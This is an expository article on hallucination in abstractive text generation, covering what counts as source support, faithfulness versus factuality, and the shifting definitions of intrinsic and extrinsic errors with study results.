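# Hallucination in abstractive text generation: intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and how they are classified and counted

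## What it means for a source to support a text

Abstractive text generation means producing text in new wording from a source, which is the document or documents that the text should report. Large language models do this when they summarise a court judgment or rewrite a maintenance manual for beginners. The result usually reads well whether or not its content came from the source. Researchers call content that the source does not support a *hallucination*. They commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which are built from the source's own material, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. Identifying either kind requires first deciding what it takes for a source to support a sentence that it does not contain.

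A text can be judged by whether a source supports it only if it is meant to be based on one. A short story has no source, and its writer is expected to invent things. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of open-ended writing from tasks such as summarising a document or turning data into prose. Answering a question from supplied documents also relies on a source, as does text simplification, which puts a difficult passage into easier words.

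A source can be something other than prose, such as a table. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had models describe tables, including one of the baseball player Manny Trillo's career statistics. One description gave Trillo 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. Both numbers are in the table, but 1,780 is his number of games and 1,562 is his number of hits.

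### Copying and rewording

Extractive generation copies passages from the source, while abstractive generation composes new ones. Take a sentence from an invented judgment:

> On 4 March 2025 the court dismissed Harlow's claim against Brent Pumps because Harlow had filed it eleven days after the two-year limit expired.

An extractive system might return "the court dismissed Harlow's claim against Brent Pumps", copied from the original, while an abstractive system might return "Harlow's lawsuit failed because it came too late". The words "lawsuit", "failed" and "too late" are new, so a reader has to decide whether they mean the same thing as the judge's words.

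Real systems mix copying and rewording. *Neural Language Generation*, a 2020 overview of the field, notes that abstractive summarisers tend to copy long passages. *Get To The Point* (2017) describes an early summariser that could either copy a word from the article or generate one. It mostly copied, giving generation an average probability of only 0.17. Much of its rewording came from shortening sentences and joining fragments, and in one tennis summary the only new word was "defeated". Current models reword far more. In *FaithBench*, a collection of hard-to-judge summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that modern models reworded so much that searching for matching strings was of limited use in finding the evidence for a statement. They built a tool that highlighted passages of similar meaning instead.

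Copying whole sentences from the source prevents some errors, such as wrong names that the source doesn't contain, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 news articles. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and that "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the clean-up but omitted the part about rubbish between them, so its summary wrongly gave the failed climbs as the reason for the team's expedition.

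The annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. This broad count includes pronouns with nothing to refer to and selections that leave a slanted impression. Summaries that implied something the article did not were much rarer. In 3.9%, a pronoun or similar phrase referred to the wrong thing, as in the Everest case, and in 1.1%, the summary joined two statements that had no such connection in the article.

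### Stated, inferable or neither

A source supports a statement if it contains the statement, in any wording, or if a competent reader could infer the statement from it. Maynez and colleagues likewise exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document from their definition of hallucination.

The Harlow judgment shows the limit of the allowance. "The court threw out Harlow's case against Brent Pumps" is a paraphrase. "Harlow would have met the deadline by filing two weeks earlier" appears nowhere in the judgment, but it is a valid inference because the claim was only eleven days late. "The court found that Brent Pumps had done nothing wrong" is unsupported, because the court dismissed the claim for lateness and the source contains no finding about fault. A reader with no legal training might well mistake a dismissal for an acquittal, so the definition requires a *competent*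 reader.

Rashkin and colleagues turned this idea into a test for annotators. The annotator puts "According to the source" in front of the statement and asks whether a generic hearer would agree with the result. Their main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when the album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because trivial subtraction gives it from his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968.

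Another of their examples is less clear-cut. A source lists the running times of "The Fellowship of the Ring", "The Two Towers" and "The Return of the King" as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the generated text gives 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions.

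How much a reader may bring along is the weak point of every definition of support. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to fix it by allowing knowledge of the language and nothing else. Within that limit they separate two kinds of supported sentence:

- An *explicitly supported* sentence follows from the document, and every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent there.
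- An *implicitly supported* sentence also follows from the document, but at least one of its elements has no such equivalent. One of their documents reports that the city of Eugene won the 2021 athletics world championships and that Osaka had received the 2007 event "without a bidding process". The summary adds that Eugene's was not the first such award. The article never puts it that way, though it plainly follows.

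Ding and colleagues use a separate class for statements that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket would call this a paraphrase, but others would find no mention of six Masters wins in the article. About 9% of the sentences in their collection fell into this class. Whether a true addition of this kind is an error at all is a separate dispute.

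Evaluators can also reduce the problem by being strict. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a language model acting as judge to accept a claim only if the source supports it directly or "trivially" entails it, and to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. A source *entails* a statement if the statement follows from it; in work on language, this usually covers what a reader would reasonably conclude, not only what can be strictly proved. Under that rule, Harrison's age probably counts as supported, and the trilogy's length may not. The rule makes verdicts more uniform but rejects some inferences that a competent reader would accept.

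### Claims and spans

Generated sentences are often partly right, so a verdict on a whole sentence can hide where the trouble is. Consider this sentence about the Harlow judgment: "Harlow, a former employee of Brent Pumps, filed the claim eleven days late and lost on 4 March 2025." It contains at least four claims, a *claim* being the smallest statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own:

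1. Harlow used to work for Brent Pumps.
2. Harlow filed the claim eleven days late.
3. Harlow lost.
4. The loss came on 4 March 2025.

The judgment supports the last three claims but not the first. A *span* is a marked stretch of words in the generated text, and here an annotator would mark "a former employee of Brent Pumps". The span shows where the error is, but it cannot be true or false until someone expands it into the first claim on the list.

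*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking text against a source, treats a sentence as a conjunction of smaller facts. The source entails the sentence if it entails all of these facts, and contradicts the sentence if it contradicts at least one. Otherwise, the relation is neutral. For a yes-or-no verdict, contradicted and neutral sentences both count as unsupported. An example in *SEVA* (2026), which presents another checking system, shows that one wrong detail is enough to make a sentence unsupported. The generated sentence is "The study involved 500 participants from 12 countries", but the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The source supports the number of participants but not the number of countries, so the whole sentence is unsupported.

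The smallest claim in a sentence is hard to define. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but one can also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists", and there is no rule for when to stop.

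The way a sentence is split into claims can change the percentage reported as supported. *FActScore* (2023), which popularised this kind of checking, splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and scores it by the share that a reference collection supports. With the claims listed above, the Harlow sentence scores three out of four, or 75%. If the second claim is split into "Harlow filed a claim" and "the filing was eleven days late", the score rises to 80%, though under an all-or-nothing rule the sentence is unsupported either way.

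Splitting can also remove context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence reporting that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is much broader than the sentence, and a checker could reject it based on Smith's views about healthcare. Rashkin and colleagues restore the context before judging. If a system answers a question about Harrison with "he was 25 years old", they check whether George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released.

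### Faithful and factual

A text is *faithful* if it contains no hallucination, judged against its source. It is *factual* if it is true of the world, regardless of its source. A faithful text is usually factual too, because most sources are mostly right, but a text can be one without the other when the source is wrong or leaves something out. Suppose a technical note reads, in full: "Copper conducts electricity. At sea level, water boils at 90 °C."

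| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the note** | "Copper conducts electricity." | "At sea level, water boils at 90 °C." |
| **Not faithful to the note** | "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C." (contradicts the note) "Silver conducts electricity." (absent from the note) | "At sea level, water boils at 80 °C." |

The correct boiling point is a hallucination here because a summary containing it misreports the note. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *HalluLens*. A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" gives the true location but misreports the document. Silent corrections like this can harm someone checking what a contract or a witness statement contains, because they hide the mistake that person may be looking for.

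In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write the two standards as rules for labelling an answer *a* against a reference *R*. "R ⊨ c" means that R provides sufficient evidence for claim c, and "¬c" means the denial of c.

- Unfaithful: *a* contains some claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- Not factually correct: *a* contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific claim, such as a name or a date, that is false.

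Under the first rule, a statement is an error if the source doesn't support it, even if the source doesn't contradict it either. "Silver conducts electricity" breaks this rule but not the second. The second rule depends on a reliable reference. Applied to the faulty note, it would mark the correct boiling point as an error.

The choice of standard can change results a great deal. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had language models judge the same answers against short reference answers. One judge, GPT-5.4, assessed 300 answers written by Mistral-7B. When its prompt in effect asked for faithfulness, it flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had accepted. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, it flagged only 40 such answers, but it missed 17 errors, having missed none before. Much of the difference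 came from true details that the short references lacked. These results don't count against faithfulness as a standard for summaries, as Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the label "hallucinated" was being used for two different measurements.

The word "hallucination" is likewise used in two senses. In early research on text generation, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), it meant unfaithfulness to a given source. The now familiar use, for false answers that a chatbot gives from memory, came later. Kim, Gal and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is close to the definition they favour. Some papers keep both senses and add a qualifier. *Context-Fidelity Boosting*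 (2026), for example, separates "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination". From here on, "hallucination" without a qualifier means unfaithfulness to a given source.

### What a text leaves out

Omission is a separate fault from making unsupported claims, because a summary can leave out a document's most important point even when the document supports every claim the summary makes. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) describes the difference in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the new text's content that also appears in the original, so inserting unsupported material lowers it. Recall is the share of the original's content that the new text keeps, so deleting material lowers it. A measure of hallucination such as the *FActScore* percentage covers only precision, so a system can raise its score by writing less.

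Some omissions, though, change what the remaining words claim. Suppose a document reads, "The warranty covers the pump for five years if a licensed engineer installs it. The pump comes in three colours." A summary can leave out the colours and still be supported. But a summary that reads "The warranty covers the pump for five years" drops a condition, and so implies that the warranty holds even if the owner installed the pump without an engineer. The source does not support that claim, even though it contains every word of the summary. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to treat such cases as failures of support, listing text that is "missing important context" alongside text that is misleadingly worded or wrong in a small detail.

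## Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which wrongly combine information from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that isn't in the source. If a summary of the Harlow judgment states that Brent Pumps missed the deadline, the error is intrinsic, because the judgment mentions Brent Pumps, a deadline and a late filing but doesn't connect them that way. A claim that Harlow has already appealed would be extrinsic, because the judgment mentions no appeal. Later papers kept the two terms but changed their meanings, so an error that is intrinsic in one paper can be extrinsic in another.

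### The 2020 definition

The main example in the 2020 paper is a BBC article about the Conservative Party's choice of a candidate for mayor of London. Zac Goldsmith wins the nomination with 70% of 9,227 votes. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Several systems each summarised the article in one sentence, and most of the summaries contained an error.

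One summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues call this an *intrinsic* hallucination, meaning one that results from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that he ever held it.

Another summary reported the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" does not appear in the article, so it is an *extrinsic* hallucination. The phrase "2016 London mayoral election" appeared both in a system's summary and in the sentence written by the BBC's journalist. The article doesn't give the year, so "2016" is also an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is true that the election took place in 2016.

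The paper's examples imply that an error is extrinsic when the source doesn't contain the material the error is made of. This test is simpler than the paper's two descriptions of extrinsic hallucinations, neither of which is quite right. The first, that they "ignore the source material altogether", is too strong for "2016", which is a detail about the election the article covers. The second, that they add information "not directly inferable from the input document", is true of every hallucination, including the one about Khan.

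The test applies to spans, so one short phrase can contain both types. In "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", the surname and the party come from the article, which reports that Goldsmith hoped to win over UKIP supporters. The first name does not. (Nigel Farage led UKIP at the time, which may be where the system got it.)

Intrinsic errors can be hard to see because every word looks familiar from the source. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, keep the 2020 definition and give an example from a news summary, in which the boxer Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion" in Ohio. The adjectives describe the house as it is now, but the summary applies them to the time when Tyson lived there.

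### How often the two types occurred in 2020

To measure both types, Maynez and colleagues randomly chose 500 articles from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist. Four systems each summarised the 500 articles, and the journalists' sentences brought the total to 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic.

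| Who wrote the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, the 2017 summariser that could copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TCONVS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TRANS2S, a transformer (the design behind current language models) trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S, a transformer that started from BERT, a model pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
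| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

A summary counted as intrinsic if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked as intrinsic, and the same rule applied to extrinsic errors. Some summaries contained both types, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

This rule is lenient in one respect, because annotators had to be unanimous. If two of them called a word extrinsic and the third called it intrinsic, the word counted as neither, and a summary with no unanimously labelled word counted as faithful. This probably lowered the count of hallucinated summaries substantially. For a later check of whether the summaries were true, the researchers selected every machine summary "marked with at least one intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination", which came to 1,869 of the 2,000, or 93%. The unanimity rule gives an average of about 77%. The larger number presumably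 includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked.

Counting summaries this way is harsh because a single word is enough for the whole summary to count as having an error. A good summary with an extra "2016" counts the same as one that names the wrong election and the wrong winner. Counting words instead can change how systems compare. PTGEN had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors than BERTS2S, but annotators marked 12,075 extrinsic words in PTGEN's summaries and only 9,302 in BERTS2S's.

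The most surprising number in the table is the 73.1% extrinsic rate for the journalists' own sentences. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. The rest of the article need not repeat details from the opening sentence, such as a first name or a year, so the summary can contain facts that are missing from the source even though the journalist didn't make them up. The extrinsic rates therefore partly measure how XSum was put together, all the more so because the systems learned to summarise from sentences like these.

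The intrinsic rates are better evidence about the systems, since all four made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists. Not all of the journalists' 7.4% are mistakes. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" combines source material in a way the article does not support, but the statement is true.

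None of these percentages describes current language models, and they also depend heavily on the collection of articles. Systems copy much more of the text when they summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. Marfurt and Henderson adapted existing labels for 250 such summaries and found at least one hallucinated word in only 9.2% of them.

### From origin to contradiction

The most influential change came two years later in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, where Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) reviewed hallucination across summarisation, translation, dialogue and other tasks. They define an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their chapter on summarisation, they say they adopt the 2020 definition, but they restate the two types in their own way without mentioning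 that the test has changed.

In Ji and colleagues' leading example, the source reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says 2021. They call this error intrinsic because the two dates conflict. But under the 2020 test it is extrinsic, because "2021" does not appear in the source, just as "Nigel" does not appear in the BBC article. In both cases, the system replaced a detail from the source with one from elsewhere.

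Other examples in the survey still fit the old test better. In one, a chatbot receives a text that names Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal among the four leading men in tennis, and replies, "I like Roger Nadal the most!" Ji and colleagues label this intrinsic. Nothing in the text rules out the existence of a Roger Nadal, so the reply contradicts it only loosely, if at all, but the name clearly combines source material incorrectly.

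The contradiction test is convenient because existing entailment models already sort statements into entailed, contradicted or neutral. Contradicted statements count as intrinsic errors and neutral ones as extrinsic. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, formalizes the idea, using *I(x)* for the assertions in the source *x* and *O(y)* for the assertions in the generated text *y*.

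- The text has an intrinsic hallucination if some *p* in *O(y)* is logically incompatible with *I(x)*.
- It has an extrinsic hallucination if *I(x)* does not entail some *q* in *O(y)*.

As written, the formulas overlap. A consistent source never entails a statement that it contradicts, so every intrinsic hallucination also meets the condition for an extrinsic one. Gumaan's explanation in words also requires that no accessible source of knowledge can verify an extrinsic hallucination. With that condition, "2016" is neither type of hallucination, because the BBC article does not contradict it and anyone can look it up.

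"Intrinsic" is now commonly used to mean contradiction. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, say this sense has become standard, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also uses it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, attributes this sense to the early research on abstractive summarisation, although that research used the word differently.

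### Training data as a second reference

Both definitions assume a source. Chatbots often answer without one, so there is nothing for their answers to contradict or go beyond. In response, Bang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. One of their examples of an extrinsic hallucination is a chatbot's description of the book collection at "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

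The change also widened the intrinsic type. Bang and colleagues count output as an intrinsic error if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it, so "Nigel", "2016" and every other unsupported statement in a summary are intrinsic. The two types still overlap, because the extrinsic type also covers output that the input can neither support nor refute. A made-up detail that appears in neither the article nor the training data fits both types.

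Researchers who test error detectors have adopted this version. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the RAGTruth dataset as its test of intrinsic hallucination. RAGTruth's annotators marked two kinds of error: statements that conflict with the supplied text and "baseless" additions to it. Ji and colleagues would call most of those additions extrinsic.

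Citations do not always show which meaning applies. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) attributes the training-data sense to Ji and colleagues, but their survey compares the generated text with its source.

Some papers combine parts of different definitions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the input, as Ji and colleagues do, but extrinsic ones as inconsistent with the training data. An unsupported addition that agrees with the training data, such as "2016", then fits neither type. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality.

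Further meanings appeared in 2026:

- Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that researchers use the terms differently and choose a working definition. Intrinsic means an error of interpretation or reasoning, such as misreading the prompt, and extrinsic means an unsupported addition.
- *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from "internal inconsistency".
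- *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines the types by their causes inside the model. Intrinsic errors come from a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, and extrinsic errors from a lack of access to outside knowledge. Nobody can apply these labels just by comparing a text with its source.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies four of the definitions to the same errors. "Origin" is the 2020 test of where the material came from. "Contradiction" is the test from Ji and colleagues' survey. "Input or training data" is Bang and colleagues' version, and "prompt or world" comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The pump and lease examples are invented.

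| Generated text, and what the source contains | Origin | Contradiction | Input or training data | Prompt or world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan." The article mentions Khan and the office, but not that he held it. | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| "The 2016 London mayoral election." The article gives no year. | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | No error, because it is true |
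| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith." The article is about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative. | Mixed: "Nigel" is extrinsic, the link to UKIP intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "Pump B weighs 40 kg." The data sheet gives this weight for pump A and no weight for pump B. | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic if false, otherwise no error |
| "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021." The source gives 2019. | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
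| "The tenant must give 30 days' notice." One clause of the lease requires 30 days and another requires 60. | No error, because one clause supports it | Supported by one clause, intrinsic by the other | Unclear | Supported by one clause, intrinsic by the other |

The labels for Khan and pump B change because each error uses material from the source to fill in a detail the source doesn't give, so the source doesn't contradict it. If the data sheet gave pump B's weight as 55 kg, the error would be intrinsic under all four definitions. The Ebola date is the reverse case, since it does not appear in the source but contradicts a date that does.

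Every row except the last is labeled intrinsic in the "input or training data" column. That makes sense for Bang and colleagues, who want to separate errors about a supplied document from errors about what the model learned in training. But the label doesn't help someone who checks only summaries, because all the errors they find get the same one.

No definition handles the lease well. In classical logic, a self-contradictory set of statements is incompatible with every statement and also entails every statement. Because the lease contradicts itself, any summary of it, even one that mentioned only the rent, would contain an intrinsic hallucination by Gumaan's formula. Bang and colleagues list inconsistent inputs among the possible sources of intrinsic hallucination, but give no rule for judging what the model writes about them.

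Two other papers offer more usable approaches. Hajji and colleagues test models on passages that contradict themselves and treat every question about those passages as unanswerable, so a model should detect the conflict and not choose between the two statements. By that standard, "30 days" is an error unless the summary also mentions the 60. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state a "conflict policy" in advance, a rule for which information takes precedence when two pieces conflict. Contracts often contain such a rule, in a clause that makes one part prevail over another. If the lease had one, a competent reader could work out the right notice period, and a summary that gave the other would be wrong.

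Liu and colleagues propose a narrower definition of hallucination than the one used here. They count only claims that are false according to the chosen reference, so a claim that can't be confirmed or contradicted from the reference is not a hallucination.

From here on, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have their 2020 meanings, so a replaced detail such as "2021" counts as extrinsic. Whether the source contradicts a statement is a separate question worth asking about either type.

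### What the division is good for

A checker who knows the type of error knows where to look. For "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", the checker finds the passages about Khan and the passages about the mayor, and sees whether the article connects them. For "Nigel", the checker has to search the whole article to confirm that the name is missing. Checking whether an extrinsic detail is true requires evidence from elsewhere, unless the source contradicts it.

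Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic also affects which automatic checks can catch it. The simplest check flags words that do not appear in the source, which catches "Nigel" but not the claim about Khan. Marfurt and Henderson compared this kind of check with more advanced ones on the 250 CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where 26 of the 15,700 words were marked as extrinsic errors and 31 as intrinsic. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding the marked words without false alarms.

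Word matching scored 0.091 on extrinsic errors and 0.012 on intrinsic ones. The study's own method, which also used signals from inside the summariser, scored 0.349 on extrinsic errors but did no better than word matching on intrinsic ones. So few words were marked that the exact scores mean little, but the gap between the two error types is large. People also found intrinsic errors harder. On a second set of 150 sentences, individual annotators matched the majority label 86.3% of the time for extrinsic errors and 73.9% for intrinsic ones.

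Gumaan, on the other hand, writes that intrinsic hallucinations are often *easier* to detect. The two papers describe different errors. In Gumaan's example, a summary moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and a checker can point to the sentence that refutes it. If the source never mentions Rome, that error is extrinsic by the 2020 test, and word matching would find it at once. The hard cases for Marfurt and Henderson are recombinations like the one about Tyson's mansion. Anyone choosing a detector because it is "good at intrinsic errors" needs to know which kind its developers tested.

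An intrinsic error contradicts the source, so a reviewer can quote the passage that shows the mistake. For example, a reviewer who corrects "2021" can quote the source sentence containing "2019". An extrinsic error has no such passage, so a reviewer who deletes pump B's weight can only report having found no such figure. Ji and colleagues noted in 2022 that existing measures of hallucination in summaries gave a single score for both types, because telling them apart automatically was difficult.

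The training-data version is useful for testing detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. One such method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. Hajji and colleagues tested methods like this on six open models. The methods detected errors of memory well but generally failed to detect errors about a supplied passage, perhaps because a model can make the same mistake about a passage every time. A measure of the model's attention to the input did better on those errors.

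Among errors about a supplied text, the distinction between conflicts and baseless additions made much less difference. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on answers from three small models. The ranking of the measures was very similar for both kinds of error, though many of the measures were weak on this task.

### Severity, truth and cause

An error's type does not determine how serious it is. Gumaan suggests that in summaries, intrinsic errors may be serious and extrinsic ones less damaging if they are minor details. But the "President Obama" error is intrinsic and harmless. If a summary of the Harlow judgment added that Harlow has 90 days to appeal, the error would be extrinsic, and a client who relied on it could lose the right to appeal.

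An error's effect also depends on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that a cautiously worded extrinsic error that a user notices and ignores gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

Hallucinations of either type can be true. "2016" and "President Obama" are both true, though one is extrinsic and the other intrinsic. In the 2020 study, however, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

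The label is also weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic errors from a model that continues the text as if it had no document. Marfurt and Henderson suggest that intrinsic errors may also occur when the part of the model that reads the document represents it well but fails to pass this on to the part that writes. They tried to detect errors on this basis by measuring how strongly the reading part connected the pieces of a summary sentence, but the measure performed barely better than flagging every word.

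Investigating the causes of errors requires experiments on the model. Kim and colleagues study answers given from memory. When a model answers a question wrongly, they try rephrasing the question and changing the settings. If any variation produces the right answer, they conclude that the model had access to the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If none does, and its answers never express doubt, they conclude that the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible.

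## Additions that are true: when background knowledge counts as an error

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition, such as "2016" in the summary of the Goldsmith article, should count as an error. On one collection of summaries, counting true additions as errors raised a model's error rate from 49% to 84%.

### The tolerant and the strict view

Maynez and colleagues take the tolerant view, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Their argument has three steps:

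1. A summary puts a document's main points into the summariser's own words, and people who write summaries naturally draw on what they already know.
2. That knowledge can make the summary better. An engaging sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience reflects an understanding of that audience.
3. An addition is therefore acceptable if it improves the summary and is true.

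"True" here means true given both the document and background knowledge. Fact-checking annotators in the 2020 study had to reject any summary that contradicted its article. A tolerant checker could therefore accept "Silver conducts electricity" in a summary of the faulty technical note, but not the corrected boiling point of water, which contradicts the note.

The strict view counts every addition, and the case for it starts from the reader:

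1. Someone reading a summary takes it as a report of the source.
2. Nothing in the wording separates an addition from the rest, so the reader can't tell which parts came from elsewhere.
3. The reader will therefore believe that the source contains the addition. That belief is false even when the addition is true.

Rashkin and colleagues instructed annotators to apply the "According to the source" test strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. Annotators did not judge whether a statement was true, because the researchers treat the quality of the source as a separate question. This also saves work, because annotators need only the source and don't have to research every addition, as they would if true additions were allowed.

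The strict argument fails when either of its first two premises is false. A reader who asked for background doesn't expect a pure report. A system can also mark what it adds, as editors do when they put a missing first name in square brackets. Under the tolerant argument, an addition is acceptable only if it is true. The weakness here is that readers can't check additions they can't spot, so someone else has to check them.

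### A year and a statute

Adding "2016" to a one-sentence news summary does most readers no harm. It identifies the election, and they probably don't care whether the reporter wrote the year down. The tolerant view is more sensible for them. The strict view makes sense for someone who uses the summary as evidence of what the article says, such as an archivist trying to date an undated clipping.

A legal summary is harder. Suppose the judge in the Harlow case mentioned "the two-year limit" without naming a statute, and that the limit comes from section 8 of an invented Claims Act. Two summaries might add the statute in different ways:

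- "The court dismissed Harlow's claim under section 8 of the Claims Act."
- "The court dismissed Harlow's claim because it came too late. Section 8 of the Claims Act sets the two-year limit."

Both summaries identify the right section, but the first also makes a claim about the court, which cited no section. A lawyer who relied on that summary might cite the case as a ruling on section 8, and the other side would find no mention of it in the judgment. The first summary fails even the tolerant test, because its claim about the court is false even though the section is correct. The second passes the tolerant test because its added sentence is about the law, not the judgment. A strict checker would still count that sentence as an error, with some reason, because a hurried reader may assume that the judge cited the section.

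### A diagnosis in a clinical note

A forceful recent argument against literal standards comes from medicine. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, by a research team at the company Augnito, is about SOAP notes, in which a doctor records what the patient reports, what the examination finds, an assessment and a plan. The team argues that writing such a note involves interpretation, so a judge that rejects everything absent from the conversation would penalise sound medical reasoning. Developers who trained models to satisfy that judge might end up with incomplete notes.

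In the main example, a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and at night, and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a disease, but the generated note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" in its assessment.

A competent reader of this conversation, a clinician, would infer that the doctor suspects an ulcer. The conversation therefore supports "suspected peptic ulcer disease", and even a strict checker who allows inference could accept it. But the generated note lists the disease without "suspected", although the doctor had told the patient that tests were needed. A colleague reading the note could think the doctor had already made the diagnosis.

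The Augnito team had language models judge notes from 100 conversations under two sets of instructions. The first counted any claim that the conversation did not explicitly state as a hallucination, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second allowed paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and let the models consult entries from medical reference databases. The rate was then 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

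This drop overstates the effect of being strict, because the first judge also rejected plain rewording. For the ulcer conversation, the team lists ten claims that only the first judge rejected. Five just reword what the patient said, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or lisinopril for Zestril, a brand name of the same drug. Any standard that allows paraphrase would accept those. The other five are inferences, such as the ulcer, or standard clinical phrases and advice. The second judge and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same claims.

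The note also contains details that support the strict view. It describes the patient as a "54-year-old" with a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the conversation contains no age. Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, and the patient mentioned smoking for about fifteen years without saying how much. Both details may be right, but they look exactly like facts the patient supplied, and the team doesn't mention either in its analysis of the example.

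### How often additions are true

The tolerant view is more attractive if most additions are true, but in 2020 most seemed to be false. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of hallucinations were false even for BERTS2S, the best of their four systems. Only 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. Accepting those summaries would have lowered its error rate from 73.1% to 65.3% and left the ranking of the four systems unchanged.

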